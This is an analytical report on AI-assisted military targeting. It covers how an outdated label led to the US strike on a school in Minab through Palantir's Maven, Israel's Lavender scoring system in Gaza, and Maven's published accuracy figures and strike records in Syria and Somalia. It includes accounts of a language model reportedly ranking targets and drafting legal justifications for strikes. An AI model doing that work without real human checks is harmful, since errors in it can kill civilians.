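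The government created part of the time pressure itself. Officials told Bloomberg that the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault in the last days of February, which compressed the time for finalising targets. US forces planned to hit, and did hit, more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In a letter of 13 July (U.S. Senate, 2026), a group of senators had responded to reports that commanders ignored warnings for expediency by pointing out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. These accounts can both be true, because a few weeks is short compared with the year or more that the North Korean update took, but is ample time to recheck the sites on a first-day list.

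### Maven and the first-day list

Pentagon officials wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the IRGC's naval division was a high priority for Centcom. The Minab site, still classified as an IRGC facility, was entered into Palantir's Maven Smart System along with other potential targets. It eventually became one of the recommended targets for the first day, people involved in the investigation told Bloomberg. It is unclear from their account whether software ranked the site highly, whether planners chose it, or how much each contributed.

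Planners can use Maven to generate target lists from the database, including with AI tools such as Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. They can then adjust a list to favour different measures, such as distance to the target or the probability of destroying it, according to Reader Supported News. Neither measure reflects whether a target's label is still correct. They may even slightly favour outdated entries, because a fixed building at known coordinates is easy to destroy, and analysts had left fixed sites until last when updating the database.

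Staff used to take hours to list proposed targets and assess how each one served the aims of the operation. Before the Iran strikes, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes, according to people involved in the internal review. Some of the time saved had surely gone to clerical tasks, and losing it did no harm. But a person who spends an afternoon with a list also has time to question an entry, and officials haven't said what, if anything, replaced that opportunity.

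The New York Times reported that Centcom officers then created the coordinates for the strike from outdated DIA data. The coordinates correctly located a real building, so checking their precision would not have revealed the error. A Tomahawk crew works from such coordinates and would have had little chance of recognising that the target was a school.

Staff at Centcom could have caught the mistake by opening the record and checking its date. But officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and that it isn't clear why. The alerts that CNN described were in the databases and the target-development platform. It is not publicly known whether they also appeared on the screens of people working in Maven. If they did not, those people may have taken the lack of a warning to mean that the data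 was current, when the warning was only in an earlier system.

### The reviews before launch

A US target normally passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (the staff who match weapons to targets), lawyers, commanders and launch crews. These checks are not fully independent. The legal review depended on others to identify the building and was not designed to do so itself. A lawyer who reads that a building is a Guard naval facility can judge only whether attacking such a facility is lawful. Military experts told Albergotti that the target would have come off the list if somebody had identified it as a school.

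Target vetting is meant to check whether a target has been correctly identified. US doctrine describes it as an optional process that a commander starts once the command has assembled a target list. Officials review any disagreement about what the target is and examine new imagery. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping vetting for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable." The June Los Angeles Times article reports that Centcom vetted targets in the run-up to the war, but this does not establish whether officials vetted the Minab site, or how closely.

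If they did vet it, they were supposed to consider disagreements like the 2019 remark. But the remark was in a tool with no link to the database, so the vetters might not have seen it, and vetting might have failed for the same reason as the earlier reviews. New imagery offered a better chance because it did not depend on anyone finding an old note. According to Harici, satellite imagery from December 2025, about two months before the war, shows dozens of children playing in the schoolyard.

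A last human check should have come 24 to 48 hours before the strike, when reviewers normally confirm that targets are legitimate. According to Albergotti, if they had noticed an anomaly, common practice would have been to send the target for computer-vision analysis, which compares satellite images pixel by pixel for changes. Nobody has said publicly whether the reviewers requested this analysis. The procedure is awkward because it uses the tool best suited to finding changes only after a person has already suspected one.

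The civilian-harm specialists were the group most likely to ask what else was at the site. They map a target's civilian surroundings, assess whether non-combatants are present and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. The Pentagon expanded this work under President Biden, after a misidentification led to a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then dismantled most of the units. He cut several teams by about 90% overall, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team from ten to one. According to Straight Arrow News, ProPublica put the earlier total at around 200 and reported that Centcom later refilled a handful of positions for the Iran campaign.

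No member of the civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. Officials told Bloomberg this was because of the staff cuts and a separate decision to leave the group out of planning and operations. Given that decision, even a full team of ten might not have reviewed the site. The review had become routine in recent years but was not mandatory.

A rough calculation illustrates how the cuts reduced capacity. If a first look at one site takes ten minutes (an invented and probably optimistic figure), a list of 1,000 targets would need about 167 hours of work. Ten people could finish it in roughly two long days each, while one person would need more than four working weeks. Such a review would have had a decent chance of raising questions about Minab, because mapping the civilian surroundings of a compound means searching for schools, and this one was in public listings. Bloomberg's sources did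 not claim that it certainly would have.

### What part did AI play?

In the days after the strike, many critics blamed artificial intelligence. Albergotti disputed this in an article on 18 March, citing former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign, who blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists by hand. He wrote that AI in targeting mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the compound in Minab would have been a deliberate target that analysts had chosen in advance. He also argued that AI was unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at satellite imagery or a simple internet search could have prevented it. The Washington Post (2026) had reported a week earlier that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list.

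Later reporting supports much of this. The wrong label was older than Maven, and people had failed to correct it. No published account claims that a machine-learning model classified the school as a naval facility. By the test that *LongDS-Bench* uses for cascade errors, the original error was in the record, since correcting the entry would have removed the target and prevented the later errors.

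The June revelations also weaken the claim that AI would have caught the change. Albergotti wrote that officials had failed to recognise subtle changes in satellite images, but an analyst had noticed them in 2019 and recorded them in an unconnected tool, so the finding was not passed on. A change detector that wrote its findings into the same tool would have been no more useful. An automated check would have had to run near the end of the chain, on the final target list, with access to sources outside the database. A computer can do that for 1,000 sites without fatigue, but this is a narrower claim than that AI would have avoided the mistake.

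The officials who spoke to Bloomberg for the September article made a different charge, that some Centcom personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven. This could be true even if a person introduced the error, because a tool that did not create a bad record can still make people less likely to question it, whether through its speed or through a polished display that makes old and new entries look alike. In Albergotti's article, Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, also warned against relying too heavily on machine outputs and cutting short critical human review.

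A Palantir spokesperson said that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data. They also said that users of tools like Maven often come to understand the software's function differently from how the contract describes it. Palantir's position may well be correct about its legal duties, but it does not address the officials' point about what users believed. A company that knows its users misunderstand a product can correct them or change the product, and Palantir has since added checks of the underlying intelligence to Maven.

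The role of language models is less clear. Air Force Times describes Claude as semi-autonomously ranking targets by strategic importance inside Maven and drafting legal justifications for strikes. Albergotti describes a smaller role for such models, scanning and summarising documents. Neither account establishes whether a language model handled the Minab entry, or what it did if so. Drafting a legal justification would be more worrying here than summarising documents, because it would have supported a ten-year-old label with a new and fluent legal argument.

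It is uncertain whether the strike would have happened without Maven. The target was already in the database, and a staff working without Maven could also have put it on a list. However, a slower staff might not have prepared 1,000 targets for a single day. A shorter list would have left out some lower-priority sites and allowed more time for each of the others. Whether Minab would have been left out depends on its rank, which nobody has disclosed. It seems that human record-keeping produced the error and that the speed of the process, to which Maven contributed, reduced the chance of finding it.

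### The inquiry and the unpublished report

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, officials told Bloomberg. President Trump at first suggested that Iran had done it. Within a week, analysts had completed the first two phases of damage assessment, which establish basic facts such as whether a strike hit its intended target. Cohen reports that by early July commanders had not ordered the third phase, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources called the omission unprecedented for such a prominent strike.

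A US official defended replacing the third phase with the Pentagon's separate investigation, saying the case needed an independent body with no ties to agencies that had a role in the strike. This argument has some merit, because the DIA had supplied the outdated data and would have been reviewing its own work. Cohen's sources replied that both inquiries could have run at the same time. They also said that Centcom had shared what investigators learned in interviews with only a handful of officers, while other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran. If so, the people most likely to repeat the mistake were not told the lessons, and correction of any other outdated records in the database was delayed.

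Cooper had appointed an Air Force general from outside Centcom to lead the investigation. The general submitted a report in April, which then stayed with Centcom. The official who spoke to Cohen said the delay was because the failures went back years, involved several layers and needed further examination.

The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. In March, Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that the reported use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found that the United States had broken this rule by not properly checking what the building was, and described the lapse as something that "went beyond negligence". It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack amounting to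 a war crime. The finding is not binding, as Hindustan Times notes in *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The Pentagon declined to comment on the finding.

The bypassed warnings bear directly on this legal question, because an officer who approves a strike after seeing a warning that the record is out of date has accepted a known risk. If the record shows no sign of its age, an officer who relies on it may be careless or just unlucky. A thorough Pentagon report should establish which officers saw the alerts and what information the alerts contained about this site.

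The report was still unpublished in mid-October 2026. On 10 March, a White House spokesperson said the Pentagon would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA. By October, advisers to Hegseth were telling Pentagon staff that they intended to withhold it until at least after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). They had not made a final decision on timing, and a Pentagon official said the investigation was ongoing.

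The House Armed Services Committee's defence policy bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report on the Minab strike within 30 days of its completion. The Senate's draft seeks to compel the release of that report and other investigations of civilian harm. Negotiators were still working on a joint text in mid-October, so it was not yet clear which wording would survive. The choice could matter because, under the House wording, the 30 days would not begin until the Pentagon called the investigation finished, and officials told Bloomberg that it had been all but complete for months. Even then, the report would go to the committee and not necessarily to the public.

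## Lavender and linked targeting systems in Gaza

In the Gaza Strip, according to Israeli intelligence officers, software produced many of the labels itself, whereas at Minab people had written the wrong label years before any software handled it. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) began bombing Gaza after militants led by Hamas, the armed group that governed the territory, killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. About 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and was told that the army did not have that many approved targets. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, takes this exchange from an Israeli newspaper.

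Three systems reportedly helped the Israeli army find more targets. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures to strike. Lavender scores people by how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another militant group. A tracking tool called "Where's Daddy?" alerts an officer when a marked person enters his home. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* reports that the army later used its AI tools in southern Lebanon as well.

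### Testimony and documents

Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from unnamed people. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, relies on six intelligence officers who served in the war. Abraham and Rachel Szor then directed *NAZA*, a documentary that appeared in September 2026 and features 24 anonymous soldiers. (NAZA is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage.)

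The sources do not amount to 30 independent witnesses because the directors had published some of the film's testimony almost immediately in +972 and elsewhere, as they write in Los Tiempos' *NAZA* (2026). The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* points out that the 24 witnesses also cover different subjects, from an AI system to soldiers allegedly burning homes, so they do not all corroborate one another. The filmmakers say that they verified their sources' identities and that editors at the Guardian, which produced the film, could see the evidence behind it.

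The witnesses disagree on timing. Several told +972 Magazine that the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war and widened the tracking lists some weeks later. Another said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. The difference affects estimates of how many strikes the system could have influenced.

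The documents mostly describe how the systems were designed. +972 obtained footage and slides of a 2023 lecture by "Col. Yoav", who headed the AI centre of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200. He described a machine that learns the features of known militants and ranks other people by their similarity to them. Officers then set a threshold. The unit used that machine in May 2021, but +972's sources say the army developed Lavender for the current war, so the two may be related without being the same system. *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book by the unit's commander, recommends a similar machine but does not name Lavender.

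*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a RUSI analysis, concludes that nobody can fully judge the reported claims without access to the IDF's systems.

### From a score to a bombed house

In earlier wars, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer first had to cross-check the evidence of a man's rank, find his address and confirm that he was there. After 7 October, according to +972's sources, the army extended this policy to every operative of Hamas's military wing. Israel had not routinely tracked the junior ones, and checking tens of thousands of people by hand was impractical, so the army used Lavender to identify them.

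In the reported sequence, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, and a high score made a person a potential target. After a brief human check, software linked the person to a family home and tracked him until he arrived there. Officers then chose a bomb and considered how many civilians it would kill. Three sources said that the army used only unguided bombs against junior operatives, which meant destroying the whole house. A mistake at any earlier step could therefore kill everyone inside.

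The Gospel appears to be a largely separate route to a strike, because it starts from a building. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) recounts a former military chief's claim that the system produced 100 targets a day in May 2021, up from 50 a year. The IDF says the Gospel directs analysts to objects that may be connected to armed groups, and that analysts must then investigate those objects. Far less is known about how the Gospel works than about how Lavender does, so possible errors are easier to trace in the Lavender route.

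Lavender could misidentify a target when a phone changed hands. If a Hamas member gave his old phone to his brother, Lavender might link the phone's history to the brother, and the tracker would then follow the phone to the brother's home. An officer checking that the user had a male voice would hear a man. The error could pass all three steps because they relied on the same false assumption about who held the phone. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that such cases happened often and made up most of Lavender's mistakes.

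The delay between an alert and a strike adds another source of error, because a man who has come home may leave before the bomb lands. B. described aircraft arriving at 5 a.m. to bomb all the houses that officers had marked. According to +972, the military bombed houses on several occasions when the target was absent, because officers had not verified his presence in real time. The *NAZA* directors say this happened in many cases. Neither source gives a count. WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026) reports that the tracking method also used children's words to confirm that their fathers were at home. That may be better evidence than a phone's location, but an officer who relied on it would also know that a child was probably in the house.

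The army also needed to estimate how many other people were inside a building. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* describes a method that divides Gaza into 620 sectors and compares phone and Wi-Fi use in each with pre-war levels. If activity has fallen by half, officers assume that half the residents of every building in the sector have left, so they count five people in a house that used to hold ten. But displaced families tend to crowd together. If 20 relatives have moved into that house and nobody has left, the true number is 30. A power cut also lowers phone activity, which makes a full neighbourhood look half empty, and small children have no phones to count.

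The population data may have been outdated too. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found data the IDF had posted online, apparently by mistake, whose population figures matched a ten-year-old census. More than a quarter of Gaza's people had been born since that census. According to Just Security, intelligence gathered for other purposes rarely supplemented the estimate at the time of a strike.

A hypothetical calculation shows how these errors combine. Suppose the label is right for 90% of marked people, the tracked phone belongs to the right person in 90% of cases, and he is still at home at the moment of the strike in 85%. If the errors are independent, all three conditions hold in only $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.85 \approx 69\%$ of strikes. The first number matches a reported figure, but the other two are invented. The calculation also leaves out errors in the civilian estimate, so a strike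 can meet all three conditions and still kill far more civilians than the officers expected.

### The 90% figure

According to +972's sources, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found that it had correctly identified a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases, and the army then authorised its sweeping use. Nobody has published the sample, and no outside body has audited it.

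The unclear meaning of "correct" is probably a greater weakness of the check than its sample size. If the staff checked 300 people and judged 270 to be correctly marked, the 95% margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points. At one point +972 says the staff tested for affiliation with Hamas, and at another it says the remaining 10% were not members of the military wing at all. Hamas also ran ministries and a police force, so a person could be affiliated with it and still be a civilian. If the staff counted any affiliation as correct, the share of marked people who were not fighters may have been well above 10%.

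It is also unclear what evidence the staff used. If they looked at the same phone records as the software, they could have repeated its mistakes. An independent check would have needed a different source, such as a captured membership list or an informant.

Even a sound sample would give no information about the militants Lavender missed, or about whether the tracker followed the right phone. Altiorem's summary of a legal study of facial recognition in targeting combines the 10% error rate with the reported 37,000 people on Lavender's lists to suggest that the system misclassified several thousand. This is a reasonable indication of scale, but B. gave 37,000 as a peak that depended on the threshold, and nobody has said whether the sample used the same threshold.

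### Base rates in an invented case

In the reported test, "90% accurate" meant that 90% of the people the system marked were correctly marked. A reader may easily take it to mean that the system finds 90% of the members in a population, but a system could do that while wrongly marking a much larger share of the people on its list.

Suppose the army screens 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 are members of an armed group. The system finds 90% of the members and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. It flags 1,800 members and, because there are 98,000 non-members, 980 people who do not belong. The probability that a flagged person is a member is

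$$P(\text{member} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.02}{0.90 \times 0.02 + 0.01 \times 0.98} \approx 0.65$$

About 35% of the people on the list are not members, even though the system classifies 98.8% of the whole population correctly. This happens because the base rate, the share of members among the people screened, is low. If there were only 1,000 members and the error rates stayed the same, the list would contain 900 members and 990 others, so more than half the people on it would not be members.

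The invented case shows how hard the reported result is to achieve. For 90% of the invented list to be right, the system could wrongly flag only 200 of the 98,000 non-members, or about 0.2%. That is possible, but it is a good reason to want to see how the staff did the check. The case doesn't show that Lavender was wrong 35% of the time, because a fair sample of the people it marked would already reflect the base rate. However, a result from one month or district may not hold in another where members are rarer.

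### Labels and thresholds

The computer scientist Rainer Rehak says that Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning. In this method, developers have a few confirmed examples, here militants, and many people whose status they don't know. The model scores everyone by statistical similarity to the confirmed cases. Woodcock and Rehak (2026) write in *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* that somebody must then choose the score above which a person becomes a target. Without a set of known civilians, developers can't directly count how many civilians the model flags.

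A source who had worked with Lavender's data science team told +972 that the examples of militants in its training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. A model trained on their calls and contacts will tend to flag other people who communicate like civil defence workers. More computing power or cleaner phone data would not remove this error, because the model would be doing what its developers trained it to do.

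Lowering the threshold had a similar effect. B. said the officers were under constant pressure to supply more targets, and on days without enough they attacked at a lower threshold. The machine then began to return police officers and civil defence staff as targets. The table applies both changes to the invented population.

| Invented case | People flagged | Not fighters | Share not fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
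| Original threshold and labels | 2,780 | 980 | 35% |
| Lower threshold: finds 95% of members, wrongly flags 3% of others | 4,840 | 2,940 | 61% |
| Original threshold, but 500 of the 2,000 "members" are civilian employees | 2,780 | 1,430 | 51% |

The lower threshold adds 2,060 people, of whom only 100 (about 5%) are members. An accuracy figure from the old threshold would be badly misleading about these additions. In the last row, the list doesn't change. A checker who used the developers' loose definition would still report that 65% of the list was correct, although fewer than half of the people on it are fighters.

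According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), loose definitions of a military target, the 10% error margin and the integration of military systems together expanded the army's power to use force. The definition of a target seems the most important of the three because it determines what counts as an error.

War can also change how strongly a feature indicates membership. *The Human-Machine Team* lists changing phones every few months and moving frequently among the features that can raise a person's rating. Suppose that before the war 20% of members and 2% of other people did this. The habit would then raise the probability of membership from the invented 2% base rate to about 17%. If bombing and displacement push the shares to 60% and 50%, the same habit should raise it only to about 2.4%. A model that still uses the pre-war weights will rate displaced people too highly. According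 to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day*, Human Rights Watch raised this danger in 2024 but cautioned that Lavender's precise inputs were not fully accessible.

### The twenty-second check

B. told +972 that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checked only that the target was a man, and handled dozens a day. The army assumed that a woman on the list was a mistake, because the armed wings have no female members. He said that he had "zero added value as a human". A human examination of collateral damage still followed, but by B.'s account nobody checked any further whether a junior target was the right person.

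The check could catch a phone passed to a wife but not one passed to a brother or a son. In the invented case, if half of the 980 wrongly flagged people were women, removing them would cut the share of the list that was wrong from 35% to 21%. If nine in ten were men, the share would fall only to 33%. The errors that +972's sources describe, such as flagging police officers and men who shared a militant's name, suggest the second figure is closer to what happened.

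Automation bias may partly explain the officers' trust in Lavender, but the sources mainly describe a policy. They said the army essentially asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order and did not require them to look at the raw intelligence. Checking 37,000 people takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and nearly 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. An army could staff the longer review, but not if it also wanted the list within days.

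Some of the officers defended the arrangement. B. said he had more faith in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another source thought that an officer's time was worth spending only on senior commanders. B.'s argument deserves to be taken seriously, since angry and exhausted analysts also make mistakes. But supporting it would require the error rate of human analysts on the same cases, which none of the published accounts gives. The argument also supports giving the software to a careful analyst more strongly than it supports replacing that analyst.

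### The military's account

The IDF rejects much of this. In its statement to +972, it denied using AI to incriminate people, called the software an auxiliary tool and said that an analyst must independently verify every target. In June 2024, it publicly described Lavender as a database for organising and cross-referencing intelligence, and Wood and colleagues note that Israel has likened the system to a glorified Excel sheet. In October 2026, after an IDF representative had seen *NAZA*, the military published a ten-page response. Fabian quotes the military as saying that AI has "never independently selected targets to strike in the IDF" in *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’: IDF publishes full response to ‘NAZA’ film*.

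Some of the IDF's denials are compatible with the sources' testimony. A person can formally make every decision and still approve whatever the tool proposes. Software described as a "database" could also score people. The journalist David Israel (2026), in *Israeli military rejects documentary's claims of deliberate civilian targeting*, paraphrases the military as saying that Lavender helps researchers identify and prioritise potential targets, which is more than cross-referencing. The accounts do conflict over the independent check, which the IDF says its rules require and the sources say did not happen for junior targets.

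The military also argues that the film's witnesses saw only the beginning of the process. An Israeli military source in JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’* listed five stages: intelligence, operational planning, legal review, a commander's authorisation, and reassessment as new information comes in. In i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026), another official described seven stages and said that all the interviewees had served in the first. That claim is hard to reconcile with the IDF's statement of 11 September 2026 that nobody could verify whether the witnesses had served at all, though the official may have inferred their roles from what they described.

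The Guardian replied that the witnesses included people involved in operations and final authorisation. The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* responds that this matters only if those people supplied the claims about final decisions. The objection is fair when applied to the film's claims about strike approvals, but weaker against the account of Lavender, because the brief identity check took place in the intelligence stage, where B. and his colleagues worked. To answer their account, the IDF would have to show that planners or lawyers later rechecked the target's identity, and how often they rejected a name.

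Accounts of how many civilian deaths the army permitted also conflict. Two of +972's sources said the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative. The IDF says the film "NAZA" wrongly presents thresholds for referring a decision to a more senior commander as permission to kill a fixed number of civilians. According to Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *In its first detailed response to 'NAZA' documentary, IDF claims ‘fundamental errors’* (2026), the military said no threshold of 200, the film's figure for strikes on senior Hamas commanders, had ever existed. It called the actual thresholds "much lower" but did not disclose them. In either account, a decision depended partly on an estimate of the civilians present, so an undercount could let a strike proceed with less scrutiny than it needed.

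The IDF told +972 that it examines each target individually. Ben Daniel argues in his opinion essay that this is part of the problem, because approving strikes one at a time hides their combined effect. It is also hard to see an error rate by examining a single target. To measure it, the army would have to follow up a random sample of strikes and establish who had died. Just Security reports that even when the IDF reviewed its attacks, it rarely tried to count the civilians killed. The IDF says that its assessments led to reviews of hundreds of incidents. But by its own count it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, and reviews prompted by a suspected problem can't show how often the other strikes went wrong.

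## Project Maven: detection scores and civilian deaths

Journalists have published several figures for how well Project Maven, the American targeting software, recognises objects in images. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes the software contributed to, so outsiders can't connect those figures with the results of strikes.

Project Maven began in April 2017 with the narrow task of finding people, vehicles and buildings in drone footage. Drones were recording more video than analysts could watch, and the Pentagon wanted software to help. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* explains that sorting and labelling images by hand is tedious, and that tired analysts make mistakes. In December 2017, the team sent its first working algorithm to the Middle East, for use on video from a small reconnaissance drone called the ScanEagle.

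Google, the first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after protests by its employees, and Palantir replaced it. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps then worked with technology companies to develop the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) recounts a 2020 trial in which software scanned satellite images and picked out a decommissioned tank. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

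Maven now takes in more than 179 data feeds, according to GZERO Media (2026). The journalist Katrina Manson, who published a book on the project in 2026, said in an interview that every US combatant command uses it (Hendrix, 2026, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older analysis systems. This is convenient, but it leaves a headquarters with fewer other systems to check Maven against.

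"Maven" can mean the image-recognition models or the much larger platform that displays their output alongside other data. An accuracy score for the models covers only part of what the platform does. At Minab, for example, the wrong label came from a database, so a better detector would have helped only if someone had used it to check the entry.

### Published accuracy figures

The earliest and highest public accuracy figure for Maven is about 80%. The first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with that accuracy a week into combat trials, around the end of 2017, according to a Defense One report cited by Trajectory Magazine. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises an Intercept article citing Manson's book, reports that the first generation's detection accuracy was below 30%, and at times below 10%, in new terrain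 and uncertain conditions.

Both accounts could be right, because accuracy depends heavily on the scene. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow dust. In Ukraine, the algorithms performed poorly with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Correcting these distribution shifts takes new labelled examples, perhaps 10,000 images for a single algorithm, which a force entering an unfamiliar country may not have.

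The most widely quoted figures compare Maven with human analysts. In March 2026, Military Times reported that Maven correctly identifies objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. The article credits Pentagon data from a Bloomberg report that Manson wrote at the end of February 2024. She told Hendrix that she had visited the 18th Airborne Corps for a demonstration in about 2023, so the measurements are probably about three years old.

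No newer overall rate seems to be public. Image recognition has improved since 2023, so current models may well do better on the same pictures, but that wouldn't show how they perform in a new theatre. Jon Bateman, introducing an interview with Manson for the Carnegie Endowment, complained that the government won't tell the public how such systems work or whether they work.

It is also unclear what the 60% figure measures. A detector can miss a tank or mistake a tractor for one, and a single percentage can't describe both errors. Either error can lead to a bystander's death. The tractor may become a target, or a street may look empty because the detector missed a child.

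Even precise scores for the software and the analyst would not determine how well the two perform together. Suppose that the software finds a given vehicle with the published probability of 0.60 and the analyst with 0.84, and that their misses are independent. If the analyst looks only at what Maven has marked, the two find $0.60 \times 0.84 \approx 50\%$ of vehicles, far fewer than the analyst would find alone, given enough time. If both search the whole image and either may report a vehicle, they find $1 - 0.40 \times 0.16 \approx 94\%$, but their combined reports also include both sets of false alarms. A force that buys the software to save analysts' time will probably move towards the first arrangement.

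A model's confidence score may not reveal its errors. Military Times cites an experimental Air Force targeting tool, separate from Maven, that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence. Daniel Simpson, then a major general, described it to Defense One in 2021 as "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. An analyst who double-checked only the low-confidence outputs would have missed most of the tool's mistakes.

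### Targets per person

Claims about Maven's efficiency are more dramatic than the accuracy figures. In a clip broadcast in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, says that planning for about 1,000 targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months. In the Iran campaign, he says, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks.

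Taken literally, Sankar's figures show a rise from less than one target per person per week to 1,000, or between 1,300 and 2,600 times as many. He also speaks of making service members 50 times more productive than the adversary. The one person in Iran presumably relied on target files that many analysts had built over years, and it isn't clear whether the Iraq figure includes such work. Sankar also sells the product, and he didn't say how much checking the one person did.

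Manson's figures are less extreme. According to GZERO Media, she says the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them, and that the ability to cross-check is eroding at this speed. Processing a target does not mean striking it, but if 2% of processed targets were wrong (an invented rate), that would mean 20 mistakes a day at the old pace and 100 at the new one. To keep the number at 20, the error rate would have to fall to 0.4%, and none of the efficiency figures shows whether it fell.

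### The Barisha strike

A correct detection can still lead to civilian deaths. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that most US surveillance was focused on the compound itself. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

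The survivor, Barakat, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

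Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, an entry in a register of AI incidents, grades the evidence as press reporting only. If the account is right, the software worked as designed and detected a vehicle that people had missed, which a detection test would score as a success. Someone then judged the vehicle, which was near a raid, to be a threat, and that decision led to two deaths.

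Better detection may have made these deaths more likely, since a vehicle that nobody noticed would presumably have driven on. But if the vehicle had carried armed men, the same detection could have saved American lives. One strike isn't enough evidence to determine whether Maven makes operations safer for civilians.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) covers more strikes. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, published the study jointly with the Intercept on 18 November 2026. According to the study, which takes the date from Manson's reporting, Maven reached an airbase in Somalia in December 2017. US forces there were fighting al-Shabaab, an Islamist insurgent group. The study uses Airwars' records of alleged US strikes to compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the counts, which can be divided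 to get the deaths per strike.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The study concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. It does not conclude that Maven caused the rise. Because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish the software's role in enough cases. Someone who reads only the Intercept's headline could easily think the study claims more. Palantir replied that its technology was critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the remarks that Bot Mutiny quotes include no data on strikes.

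Most of the additional deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The rise in that rate accounts for the other 19. The increase in strikes is consistent with Maven's purpose of finding more targets faster, but looser rules would also increase strikes.

The rules for US strikes in Somalia became looser. US forces previously had to certify a target's identity and ensure that an attack would not injure or kill bystanders, according to The War Horse's *The Surge Nobody's Talking About*. In late March 2017, President Trump reportedly signed a directive declaring parts of the country an "area of active hostilities", which gave commanders more freedom. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used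 more private contractors.

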